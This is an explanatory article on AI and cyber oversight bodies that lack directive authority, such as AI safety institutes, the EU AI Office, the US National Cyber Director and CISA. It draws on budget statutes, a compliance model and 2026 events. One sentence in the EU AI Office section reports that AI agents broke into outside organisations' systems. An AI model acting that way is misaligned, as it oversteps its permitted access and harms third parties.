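# Convening power without directive authority in bodies charged with AI oversight

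## Oversight without the power to give orders

An oversight body is an office, board, institute or agency whose job is to monitor how others build or use a technology. In artificial intelligence (AI), many of these bodies have no legal power over the companies and departments they monitor. The best-known example is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the institutes that the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan had set up since late 2023, and listed "no regulatory powers" among their common features.

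Suppose such an institute examines a model before release and finds that it will guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computer network. The institute can explain the flaw to the developer, suggest a repair, offer to test again and ask the company to wait. If the company releases the model anyway, the institute can do nothing more, except perhaps publish what it knows. A regulator with power over the market could forbid the release based on the same finding, and fine the company for going ahead. Governments have set up many bodies like this institute, so it matters whether such bodies can change what a government, a company or an industry does.

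### What authority consists of

Directive authority is the legal power to order someone to act or stop, and to penalise refusal. Convening power is the ability to bring parties together to share information or agree on practice, without the power to order them to do so. Directive authority rests on a mandate (the subjects and people the law lets the body deal with), enforcement (the power to penalise refusal) and a budget (the money and staff to do the work). A body can have one of these without the others, so it may hold directive authority only in part.

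The US National Cyber Director, a White House official, has a very wide mandate. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section, the Director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, coordinates national strategy and reviews departments' annual budget proposals. But the review produces only advice, and the same section doesn't change the authority of any department head. DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director*, concluded that the office has no independent authority apart from hiring its own staff. The president may, however, delegate presidential powers to the Director, as a Senate-confirmed official.

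The UK institute had about £100 million by Araujo and colleagues' count, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart, but it had no enforcement powers. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can carry out inspections and seek heavy fines. But Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judges it badly understaffed for the job and cites a recommendation that its supervisory staff for these models grow to at least 160 by 2030.

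### Tools, intermediaries and threats

A body that cannot give orders may still have other means of influence. In 1983, the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted everything a government can use to influence the world into four tools. Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir of his work, describe them as nodality (roughly, being well placed to send out and take in information), authority (the power to issue binding orders and to insist on answers), treasure (money) and organisation (a government's own employees). IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017) explains nodality as being at the centre of social and information networks.

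Hood also argued that governments use each tool both to change things, as an "effector", and to find things out, as a "detector". A body without authority has no right to demand information or give orders, so a safety institute sees an unreleased model only because the developer lets it. Hood wondered whether collecting tools was any better than collecting stamps, and decided that it mostly helps people make sense of a complicated picture. His scheme lists the tools but gives no way of predicting when information or money can replace an order.

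A body with few tools of its own may also work through an intermediary. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) calls this orchestration when the intermediary takes part voluntarily and shares the governor's goal. The paper contrasts it with delegation, in which a principal grants authority to an agent and can take it back, as when a city contracts out its water supply. An orchestrator can only offer support, such as money, guidance or a public endorsement, and withdraw it if a partner strays. One of the paper's examples is the World Health Organization, which built internet-based networks for spreading news of disease outbreaks while some member states still wanted a monopoly on reporting them. By the time those states noticed, the networks had done well in the SARS epidemic, and the states ratified them.

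The method's characteristic weakness is that an orchestrator has to pick partners for their goals, so it often ends up with partners that are willing but unable. A principal, by contrast, can pick the most capable agent and police it, and its usual problem is that the agent is unwilling. In post-war Kosovo, foreign donors backed multi-ethnic civic groups to promote reconciliation, but people on all sides of the ethnic divide despised those groups for refusing to take sides. Support can also backfire when it succeeds in strengthening a partner. After 1992, European governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions, and two decades later many of those banks lobbied to move supervision from the national to the European level.

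In AI oversight, orchestration seems to describe a cyber coordinator working through departments, or a standards body working through engineers, better than it describes a safety institute dealing with a developer. The developer is both the intermediary and the target, and it may stop sharing the institute's goal when pursuing it would mean missing a launch date.

A company might go along with a request it dislikes because there is a backstop, a legal power, usually held by a different body, that could be used if the voluntary request fails. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, asked whether voluntary arrangements work by themselves or need a "shadow of hierarchy", meaning the prospect of legislative or executive decisions. A backstop is one source of that shadow.

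The European cases they introduce mostly support the need for a threat of legislation. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in the plastics and paper industries. The plastics industry acted because it feared legislation, and the paper industry because it feared stricter legislation. Once the schemes were running, government neither monitored them strictly nor imposed sanctions. The plastics scheme performed poorly, while strong market incentives kept the paper scheme effective. A threat can therefore lead an industry to make commitments without ensuring that it keeps them. Disagreement among those making the threat also weakens it. One Commission department wanted legislation and another preferred self-regulation, which made legislation less believable.

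The "shadow of hierarchy", meaning the threat that government will legislate or intervene, does not explain every success. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that European competition policy became more effective because the Commission manoeuvred to protect its autonomy from the member states.

### When a firm agrees to a request

A little algebra makes the role of the threat clearer. Let *c* be what it costs a firm to comply with a voluntary request, and *b* the benefit of cooperating, such as free expert testing or official goodwill. Let *p* be the chance that someone compels or punishes the firm if it refuses, and *L* the loss it suffers if that happens. Complying leaves the firm with *b* − *c*. Refusing leaves it with an expected loss of *pL*. The firm therefore complies if

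*c* ≤ *b* + *pL*

With the invented values *c* = 10, *b* = 3 and *L* = 100, a firm that puts the chance of compulsion at 5% refuses, because the right-hand side is 3 + 5 = 8, which is less than 10. At 10% the right-hand side is 13 and the firm complies. It switches at 7%, which is (*c* − *b*)/*L*. Real firms do not know these quantities, and they act on a guess about *p* that may be badly wrong. Still, the example shows how a fairly unlikely threat can be enough to make a firm comply when the loss behind it is large, and why no threat is necessary when *b* exceeds *c*.

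The condition treats compliance as all or nothing, but firms can also bargain over how much they will do. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter that negotiates with a regulator while legislation is possible. With a single firm, there is always some agreement that suits both sides, and the firm generally cuts more pollution when legislation is more likely. A weak threat of legislation therefore still leads to an agreement, but the firm agrees to do little. This is a reason not to be too impressed merely because a company has made a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges it to make or keep.

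Segerson and Miceli found that when several firms are involved, free-riding can make an agreement less likely. The simple condition can show why. Suppose the threatened law would apply to the whole industry, and one firm's cooperation lowers the chance of that law only from 10% to 8%. Complying then reduces the firm's expected loss by 2% of 100, or 2. Since 3 + 2 = 5 is well below 10, the firm would rather leave cooperation to its competitors.

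Companies' cooperation can also weaken the threat that prompted it. In 2026 President Trump pulled an early draft of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) says he was reportedly swayed in part by the argument that leading AI companies had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US safety institute, test their models.

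A lever is a means of influence that may do part of the work of directive authority, and each one acts on some term of the condition:

- Technical help lowers *c*, and so do standards, since a firm need not work out good practice for itself. Standards can also raise *p* once a law or a contract refers to them.
- Government purchasing raises *b*, because the firm that cooperates can win the contract.
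- Access to models, above all through pre-deployment testing (examination by an outside body before release), raises *b* if the developer learns something useful. It raises *p* as well, because an outsider now knows about the flaw.
- A reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell a named body about an incident, a test result or a plan, raises *p*. Somebody has to notice a refusal before anybody can punish it. If others notice half of all refusals and act on a fifth of those, *p* is 10%; if they notice only a quarter, it is 5%, and the firm in the example changes its answer.
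- A duty to reply, an obligation to answer a recommendation publicly by accepting it or giving reasons for refusing, adds embarrassment to the cost of saying no, and so works mainly on *L*.
- Closeness to a head of government raises *p*, at least for departments, since the head of government can give the order that the adviser cannot.
- The threat that someone else will compel works on *p* and *L* together.

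### What counts as changed practice

Claims that a body "works" often conflate four measures: attendance, promises, behaviour and outcomes. In the hospital example, the developer might send staff to the institute's workshops. It might also sign a commitment to let the institute test its frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. It might then delay a release until it has repaired the flaw, and hospitals might suffer fewer attacks. None of these guarantees the next. Attendance and promises are by far the easiest to count, while outcomes depend on many things besides the developer, including how well hospitals run their own networks.

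Scholars use terms such as "policy performance" differently, which makes it easy to read too much into the literature. Héritier and Lehmkuhl use it to cover decisions and first steps, such as spending money or hiring staff, but explicitly exclude long-term changes in behaviour. Their evidence for the shadow of hierarchy therefore bears more on promises and early action than on lasting change.

An oversight body may take credit for real changes in behaviour that it did not cause. Firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and those that join may be the ones that were going to act anyway. Suppose ten developers join and eight of them repair the flaws that testers find. If six would have done so regardless, the programme changed the conduct of two. Estimating how many would have acted anyway requires a comparison with similar firms that stayed out, and there are few frontier developers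 to compare.

Environmental policy has a longer record with voluntary programmes. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, on two American schemes for cutting greenhouse gases, identifies self-selection as a major difficulty in judging any such programme. It concludes that voluntary programmes can reduce emissions but that it would be a mistake to expect very dramatic effects. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that self-selection and poor, doubtful data have led people to overstate what these programmes achieve.

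### Who can compel what

The EU AI Office has powers that the other bodies lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. If it finds noncompliance or serious systemic risk, it can require a provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph's account of these powers includes no licence that a developer must obtain before release, so the regulator in the hospital example would still have to step in rather than withhold permission.

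The Office also starts with voluntary requests. The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The Office sent these requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, but a safety institute without formal powers could only have asked the companies again.

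The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory cybersecurity instructions to federal civilian agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and is the parent body of CAISI. The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The table's entries for the two safety institutes are based on the position Araujo and colleagues described in 2024.

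| Body | Can compel | Cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| US National Cyber Director | Nothing on its own authority | Departments to change their budgets or follow its plans |
| CISA (US) | Federal civilian agencies, through binding operational directives | Companies or states to follow those directives |
| NIST (US) | Nothing by its own order | Anyone to adopt its standards, unless a law, an agency or a contract requires it |
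| CAISI (US) | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | Developers to grant access, repair a flaw or delay a release |
| UK AISI | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | Developers to grant access, repair a flaw or delay a release |
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU: documents, access, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines behind them | Developers that do not offer such models in the EU |

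## Cyber coordinators in the White House

American presidents have tried, on and off for more than two decades, to coordinate the government's cybersecurity through a small White House office. The coordinator has no legal power over the departments, which run their own networks, draft their own budgets and answer to their own secretaries. But a coordinator who sees the president regularly can ask the president, the only person who can give a secretary orders, to resolve a dispute, so a secretary may prefer to settle it first.

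This influence depends on how likely departments think the president is to back the coordinator. In the earlier numerical example, a firm complied if it saw at least a 7% chance of being compelled. A department facing the same potential gains and losses would comply if its secretary saw a 10% chance that the president would back the coordinator. If the secretary then saw the president ignore the coordinator on another matter and lowered that estimate to 5%, the department would stop complying, even though the law had not changed.

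### From coordinator to director

Frazier traces the arrangement to George W. Bush, who designated one person in the White House to help manage cyber initiatives. The formal post of Cybersecurity Coordinator dates from December 2009, under Barack Obama, according to *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

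The coordinator started slowly. In 2010 GAO found that the post's authority and capacity to develop a national approach were still evolving. In 2013 it recommended that the coordinator write an overarching federal strategy, and White House national security staff replied that another strategy document would not help. In October 2015 the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the federal chief information officer issued the document that satisfied GAO. OMB prepares the president's budget, which gives departments a reason to pay attention to what it sends them.

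Presidents had created the post at their own discretion and could abolish it the same way. John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser, eliminated it in May 2018. The White House issued a new cyber strategy that September, and GAO found that it named no official with overall responsibility for coordinating the effort. By 2020 GAO was suggesting that Congress establish a White House leadership post by law and give it commensurate authority, for example over budgets and resources.

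In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended creating a statutory post for a director, who would be confirmed by the Senate and have a supporting office. Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding (2020), three of the commission's fourteen members, testified in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act* that Congress had set it up to find a consensus on defending the country against major cyberattacks.

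*How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* (Costello and Montgomery, 2021) set out the reasoning of the commission's staff. The role had grown and shrunk between administrations, and some had left it empty. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, could do operational work, but it could do little to persuade other departments when their own interests conflicted with its requests. The paper compared the proposal to the White House science office, which Congress established in 1976 partly because Richard Nixon had abolished his science advisory committee.

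Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021. Representative Jim Langevin, who championed it, wanted a director with "policy and budgetary authority to reach across government" (quoted in Frazier). The statute gave the director a permanent office and a long list of duties, but only a right to comment on budgets. The office can still lack a confirmed director, because, as DeBacker points out, the president has no legal duty to nominate anyone when the post falls vacant. After the first director, Chris Inglis, resigned in February 2023, an acting director ran the office until the Senate confirmed Harry Coker that December.

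### The Director's powers

The Director's first duty is to advise the president, who need not ask for that advice and may consult someone else. The executive branch holds that Congress cannot constitutionally require a president to consult a particular official, and DeBacker notes that federal courts have suggested the same.

The National Cyber Director had a rival almost at once, because by February 2021 Joe Biden had created the post of deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technologies. Costello and Montgomery expected the deputy adviser to lead the drafting of the national cyber strategy, with the Director offering advice. They also expected the two to share control of the group that coordinates the response to major cyber incidents, which the Director was originally meant to manage.

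The Director also monitors whether departments carry out the national strategy, recommends changes to their policies, organisation, staffing and use of resources, and reports on progress to the president and Congress each year. The office's plan for the strategy that the White House published in March 2023 listed 69 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a completion date. Its staff told GAO that they met monthly with every agency in the plan and could take disagreements to assistant and deputy secretaries. The plan was public, so outsiders could also see which agencies had missed a date.

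The Director's annual budget review produces only advice, so a secretary who receives an unfavourable comment can disregard it. The section of the U.S. Code on the Director does not require the Director to send the comment to Congress, or the secretary to answer it.

The Office of the National Cyber Director has partly made up for its lack of directive authority by relying on OMB's influence. GAO's *Kick-Starting the Office of the National Cyber Director* (2022) reports that one of the Director's deputies also worked inside OMB as the federal chief information security officer. In June 2023 the two offices sent departments a joint memorandum on their cybersecurity priorities for the 2025 budget. Ignoring such a memorandum is riskier for a department because OMB will review its budget request.

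The Director coordinates the government's response to a major cyberattack, but the president has to approve the plans beforehand. The Director may not direct a military operation, a criminal investigation, diplomatic activity or intelligence work. The Director can issue regulations, a power Costello and Montgomery describe as rare for a White House office. But those regulations can only carry out duties already in the statute, so they cannot create a power over departments that Congress withheld.

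The president could delegate directive authority over private firms to the Director. DeBacker suggests, for instance, that the president could delegate emergency economic powers so that the Director could require companies to report foreign cyberattacks. Powers under the Defense Production Act would go further, since they include making companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. The president could withdraw either delegation at any time, though, so the Director would depend on the president's confidence as much as before.

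### The drug policy office and the Trade Representative

The Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) also coordinates departments from inside the Executive Office of the President, but its director has far more power over money than the Cyber Director. If a department asks for $60 million for a programme that the Cyber Director thinks needs $100 million, the Cyber Director can write to the secretary, but the request goes forward at $60 million unless the secretary agrees to raise it.

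Drug budgets work differently under the U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors*:

1. The agency sends its drug budget request to the drug policy director before OMB receives it.
2. If the director finds the request inadequate, the director writes back with the funding levels and initiatives that would make it adequate.
3. The agency head must include them in the submission to OMB, so the request now goes forward at $100 million. The agency attaches a statement of what the change would do to its other work, and sends Congress a copy.
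4. The director checks the submission and tells Congress in writing whether it contains enough money, either certifying or "decertifying" it.

The third step gives ONDCP a stronger power than refusing certification, which people often describe as its special power, because the director's figure replaces the agency's. The president can still propose less and Congress can still vote less, but the director sets the starting figure, and Congress has a record of it.

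The director's power over spending continues after Congress appropriates the money. An agency needs the director's approval before asking Congress to move more than $5 million, or 10% of a programme or account, although it can appeal to the president, and the request counts as approved if the director doesn't respond within 30 days. The director can also issue a "fund control notice" specifying when an agency must commit its money and on what activities, as long as this doesn't contradict an appropriation or another law. If an official spends money in violation of the notice, the agency head may suspend or dismiss that person at the director's request. This is close to directive authority, except that the agency head decides whether to impose the penalty. Intelligence programmes are generally exempt.

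The US Trade Representative, who negotiates the country's trade agreements, has no comparable power over other departments' budgets. The U.S. Code's *Structure, functions, powers, and personnel* gives the Representative "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating how departments carry it out. The Representative also issues policy guidance to departments, chairs the interagency trade body and answers to Congress as well as the president. USTR's *Interagency Role* describes tiers of committees through which other agencies advise the office as it decides the government's position.

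Like the Cyber Director, the Trade Representative can use other agencies' staff only with those agencies' consent. But the Representative leads the negotiations, so a department that wants something in a trade agreement has to persuade that office. Departments need the Cyber Director much less, because the Director controls nothing they are waiting for. This difference may matter more than the phrase "primary responsibility".

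The State Department led on trade until Congress created a special representative in 1962, and the office then grew in stages. Frazier says that Congress had written the office's primary responsibility into law by the end of the 1970s. According to USTR's own history, this happened in 1988, when Congress codified a status that a reorganisation plan and an executive order had already established. The president had therefore given the office its leading role before the statute confirmed it, so trade is a weaker example of a law creating influence where none existed.

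| | National Cyber Director | Drug policy director | Trade Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments' budget requests | Reviews them and advises department heads | Sets funding levels that agencies must request, then certifies or decertifies to Congress | No power in the office's main statute |
| Money already voted | No power | Approves large transfers; can direct the timing and purpose of spending | No power in the office's main statute |
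| Departments' policies | Recommends changes | Notifies agencies that depart from the strategy, with copies to the president and Congress | Issues and coordinates guidance, consistent with other laws |
| Work of its own | Drafts response plans for the president's approval | Writes the national drug strategy | Leads trade negotiations |

These comparisons concern legal power. They don't show that American drug or trade policy is better coordinated than cyber policy, let alone that it has produced better outcomes.

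### What the cyber office achieved

GAO reviewed the 2023 strategy and its implementation plan against six features that it thinks a national strategy should have. The two documents fully met four: they explained their purpose, defined the problem and its risks, fit with other strategies, and assigned roles to agencies. GAO had at first also criticized the arrangements for coordination, but withdrew that criticism when the office supplied more information about how it worked with agencies.

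The documents only partly addressed the other two features, performance measures and cost. The plan had deadlines and deliverables, but no measures of whether the work was making anyone safer. The office replied that good measures of this kind do not yet exist in cybersecurity. GAO suggested using the Treasury's data on ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment; the reported total for 2021 was about $886 million. The office objected that GAO's examples measured output rather than outcomes. That objection was fair for some examples, such as the number of threat alerts, but money lost to ransomware looks much closer to an outcome.

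The office, whose main financial power is to comment on other agencies' budgets, refused to publish cost estimates for any of the initiatives in its own strategy. It said that OMB's rules barred it from disclosing future budget plans. GAO thought that at least the expensive initiatives needed estimates. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) records that the office still disagreed in August 2025, though it was by then promising outcome measures for the plan's 2026 update.

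GAO was grading documents when it gave a score of four out of six. Better evidence of how agencies behaved is the office's own count, which shows that they had completed 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of September 2023. Monthly meetings may well have contributed to this high rate, but agencies had helped to write the plan, and some may have included in it work they already intended to do.

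Mark Montgomery, who had explained the new post in 2021, and Annie Fixler were two of the office's original advocates, but they gave a harsher verdict in FDD's *5 Urgent Tasks for the New National Cyber Director* (2025). They acknowledged that the office had "not performed up to expectations", especially in making federal cyber policy coherent. They blamed the difficulty of the job, turf battles with the National Security Council, and agencies that refused to align their budgets and priorities with the office's directions. Departments had also weakened a 2024 policy on critical infrastructure when they commented on the draft during clearance. By August 2025 the office had fewer than half of the 75 staff that Montgomery and Fixler understood the law to allow.

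Montgomery and Fixler want a stronger office, and blaming turf wars supports their case. But they had also campaigned for the office, so they had good reason to defend it. Costello and Montgomery anticipated the problem in 2021, when they wrote that cyber policy reaches the president by consensus and that Cabinet members rarely consent to anything that shrinks their own role. A coordinator can get past this only by going to the president, and cannot do so routinely.

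### The order of May 2026

Sean Cairncross, the third National Cyber Director, took office in August 2025. He had held political and managerial posts but told the Senate that he lacked a technical background in cyber. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and other new models raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Congress had created his office to coordinate the response to this kind of problem.

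Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the lead instead. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that financial institutions had warned that advanced AI models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems the institutions use to send each other money. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, described a turf clash in which Bessent complained that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. Frazier, citing Politico, identified the official as Cairncross.

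The Director had the statutory title, but Bessent had a large department, a seat in the Cabinet and a worried industry supplying him with information. These advantages help explain why the Treasury could move first, though people in the technology industry questioned its expertise in software flaws.

Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) lists Cairncross among those involved in the process, with Bessent, the White House chief of staff and the president's science adviser. According to sources cited in The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, the draft gave his office 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. So he may have had a substantial role in carrying out the order even if someone else led the push for it.

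*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) examines a leaked draft. Most of it concerned the government's own defences: CISA would issue directives to civilian agencies, the personnel office would expand cyber hiring, and the Treasury would lead a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Another part let developers offer the government access to their most capable models before release, for up to 90 days. The draft expressly ruled out any mandatory licence.

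The White House invited company leaders to watch the president sign the AI executive order on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly indicated he would not oppose the voluntary testing. He then told Trump that the testing could work as a licensing regime in practice, and that a later administration might make it compulsory.

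Frazier writes that neither Cairncross nor Bessent had advance notice of the cancellation. Cairncross, the principal adviser on cybersecurity, held a statutory office and Bessent ran the Treasury, but Sacks, a private citizen with access to the president, seems to have had more influence than either. Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, however, and one of them told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Trump may have needed little persuading from Sacks. He signed a revised, still voluntary order on 2 June.

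Cairncross left in November 2026, and accounts differ on why. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was stepping down to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before the new Senate sat in January. In *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director*, Stanciuc (2026) cited a source who said that Trump "fully supported" firing him. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Trump's aide Stephen Miller had pushed for his removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials.

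Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, described Cairncross as a once-close ally of the president who lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security. If that is right, appointing a director whom the president already trusts is not a lasting solution, because the director can lose that trust through the disputes that come with the job.

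Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. DiMolfetta (2026) then reported, in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, that Clayton would run the office while Davies sought confirmation, on top of his intelligence and AI duties. Unlike the drug policy statute, the Cyber Director's statute does not forbid the director to hold any other federal job, and it does not name the deputy as stand-in.

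### Whether a statute can replace the president's confidence

Before the first Cyber Director took office, Costello and Montgomery considered whether the post had the powers it needed. They wrote "No, not through legislation alone", and said that Congress had intended this. The White House chief of staff and the national security adviser, the president's two most powerful aides, draw their influence from convention and closeness to the president rather than from law. Costello and Montgomery expected executive orders and custom to define the Cyber Director's role more fully over time.

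Reformers think this arrangement depends too much on personalities. Frazier wants Congress to copy the trade statute and give the Director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy and "lead responsibility" for the response to emerging cyber risks. He would also let the office check that agencies' regulations do not conflict, and give it more authority over their cyber spending. The Solarium commission made a similar case for overseeing spending, warning that without such oversight federal resources go missing, overlap or end up scattered.

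The opposing view, which DeBacker presents as the executive branch's own, is that presidents are entitled to organise their advisers as they like. The argument is partly constitutional and partly practical, because a president who distrusts the official Congress has chosen for the job will call someone else. The events of May 2026 are good evidence that presidents will do this, but whether they should is harder to say. A president free to listen to Bessent could respond to a danger that the designated adviser was reportedly slow to act on. That freedom also allowed a few calls to undo weeks of drafting without the drafters getting a hearing.

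A "lead responsibility" clause would probably have changed less than its supporters hope. Cairncross would have had a stronger claim to run the drafting, but Trump could still have taken Sacks's call. If Bessent was right about the pace, the clause would also have strengthened the official who was causing the delay. Giving one office the lead helps when that office is competent and willing, but otherwise it makes it harder for anyone else to step in.

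Budget power on the drug policy model looks more promising. It works every year without the president's attention. The constitutional objection also has less force, because budget power governs what departments submit rather than whom the president consults. Departments could still appeal to the president over large transfers. Budget power might also open the office to more scrutiny. DeBacker argues that the office is exempt from freedom-of-information requests because it has no substantial authority independent of the president, and powers granted by Congress would weaken that argument.

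With such powers, a Director who feared AI-assisted attacks could have added money for stronger defences to departments' budget requests, whether or not the president signed an order. But the money would have reached only the government's own networks, and the Director still could not have made an AI developer submit a model for testing.

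## CISA's early years

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order a federal department to fix a dangerous flaw in its website, but it can generally only recommend that a water utility, county election office or software company fix the same flaw. CISA has worked with both groups since Congress created it in November 2018, often using the same scanning tools, so its record allows a rough comparison of what one body achieves with and without the power to give orders. The comparison is rough because departments and companies also differ in other ways. For example, a department answers to the president and Congress and cannot go out of business.

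The power to issue binding operational directives to other civilian agencies is older than CISA. A 2014 law gave it to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent. In C4ISRNET (2017), Chris Jaikaran, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, called this arrangement unique in the federal government because one cabinet department could tell another how to use its resources. Gabriel Taran, a DHS lawyer, recalled in FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019) that the other departments "didn't trust DHS necessarily to do this".

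### How a directive works

The 2019 directive on internet-facing systems, CISA's *BOD 19-02*, set up this routine:

1. CISA scans the public internet addresses that an agency has reported. The agency must not block the scans, and it has five working days to report any new address.
2. CISA sends the agency a weekly report of the flaws it has found. Since June 2019 it has also sent an alert within 24 hours of finding a critical or high-severity flaw.
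3. The agency has 15 days to fix a critical flaw and 30 days to fix a high-severity one, counting from the day the scan found it. An earlier directive, from May 2015, had allowed 30 days for critical flaws and set no deadline for the others.
4. If the agency misses the deadline, CISA sends it a form that already lists the overdue flaws. The agency has three working days to fill in what is holding up the repair, what it is doing in the meantime and when it expects to finish.
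5. CISA keeps scanning, so it can check for itself whether the flaw has gone.

If an agency still does nothing, CISA contacts increasingly senior officials there. DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2021) gives the timetable. CISA contacts its usual counterpart a day or two after the deadline, and again five working days later. After another five working days it contacts the agency's chief information security officer, then the chief information officer ten working days later, and the senior official responsible for risk ten working days after that. This last contact comes about six weeks after the first reminder. CISA can then bring in the leadership of DHS and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

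CISA can order an agency to act but cannot penalise a refusal, so it holds only half of directive authority as defined earlier. "We don't have the authority to slap some fine on," Jeanette Manfra, then CISA's assistant director for cybersecurity, said in remarks that FCW reported.

### Whether agencies patched faster

In April 2019 Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, said that agencies had once taken an average of 149 days to patch critical flaws and now took 20. He credited the 2015 directive, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*. But budget papers that DHS sent Congress the same month showed an on-time rate of only 52% for fiscal year 2018, against a target of 80%. MeriTalk reported this as the share of agencies, but DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2019) defines it as the share of flaws.

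Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. The 52% includes high-severity flaws, for which no directive set a deadline in 2018. DHS also acknowledged that its measure used different timelines from the 2015 directive. It apparently used the stricter timelines that became compulsory in April 2019. So agencies were missing a DHS performance target about half the time, but not necessarily disobeying an order that often.

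GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) gives DHS's figures for the order itself. The figures cover only critical flaws, and each year starts on 21 May.

| | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 30 days | 58% | 87% | 85% | 61% |
| Median days to fix | 16 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Average days to fix | 53 | 18 | 13 | 34 |

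Krebs's figure of 20 days fits this series reasonably well. A few very old flaws raise the average far above the median. If agencies fix nine flaws in 6 days each and a tenth in 150 days, the average is about 20 days, even though the median is 6 and nine of the ten repairs met the deadline.

His starting figure of 149 days is harder to check, since GAO's series begins only after the directive. In March 2018 Manfra had told Congress that the figure was more than 200 days in fiscal year 2014, according to MeriTalk. When DHS issued the directive, it knew of at least 360 critical flaws that agencies had left open for over a month, many of them for more than a year, Federal News Network reported. These old flaws would raise the average, so the drop from 149 days to 20 probably exaggerates the change for an ordinary flaw. The median, which fell from 16 days to 6, is a safer measure, though it misses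 any improvement at the very start.

DHS blamed the slump in the fourth year on a 35-day government shutdown. The shutdown explains much of the slump, but perhaps not all of it. If flaws turned up evenly through the year, and agencies missed the deadline for every flaw found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, the on-time rate would have dropped from 85% to about 70%. It actually dropped to 61%. The shutdown could account for the rest only if the backlog slowed repairs for some time afterwards.

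The rate that embarrassed DHS in 2018 rose to 59% in fiscal year 2019 and 75% in 2020, above a target that DHS had by then lowered to 70%. This may be the best evidence that the order mattered, because DHS seems to have used the same standard before and after it became compulsory. But Matthew Hartman, a CISA official, said in FedTech's *DHS Order Requires Agencies to More Quickly Patch Critical IT Vulnerabilities* (2019) that many agencies were already meeting the new deadlines under their own policies. Agencies also had other reasons to hurry after 2015, including the theft of some 4 million workers' records from the government's personnel office. No similar group of agencies went without the directive, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement it caused.

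### Orders without fines

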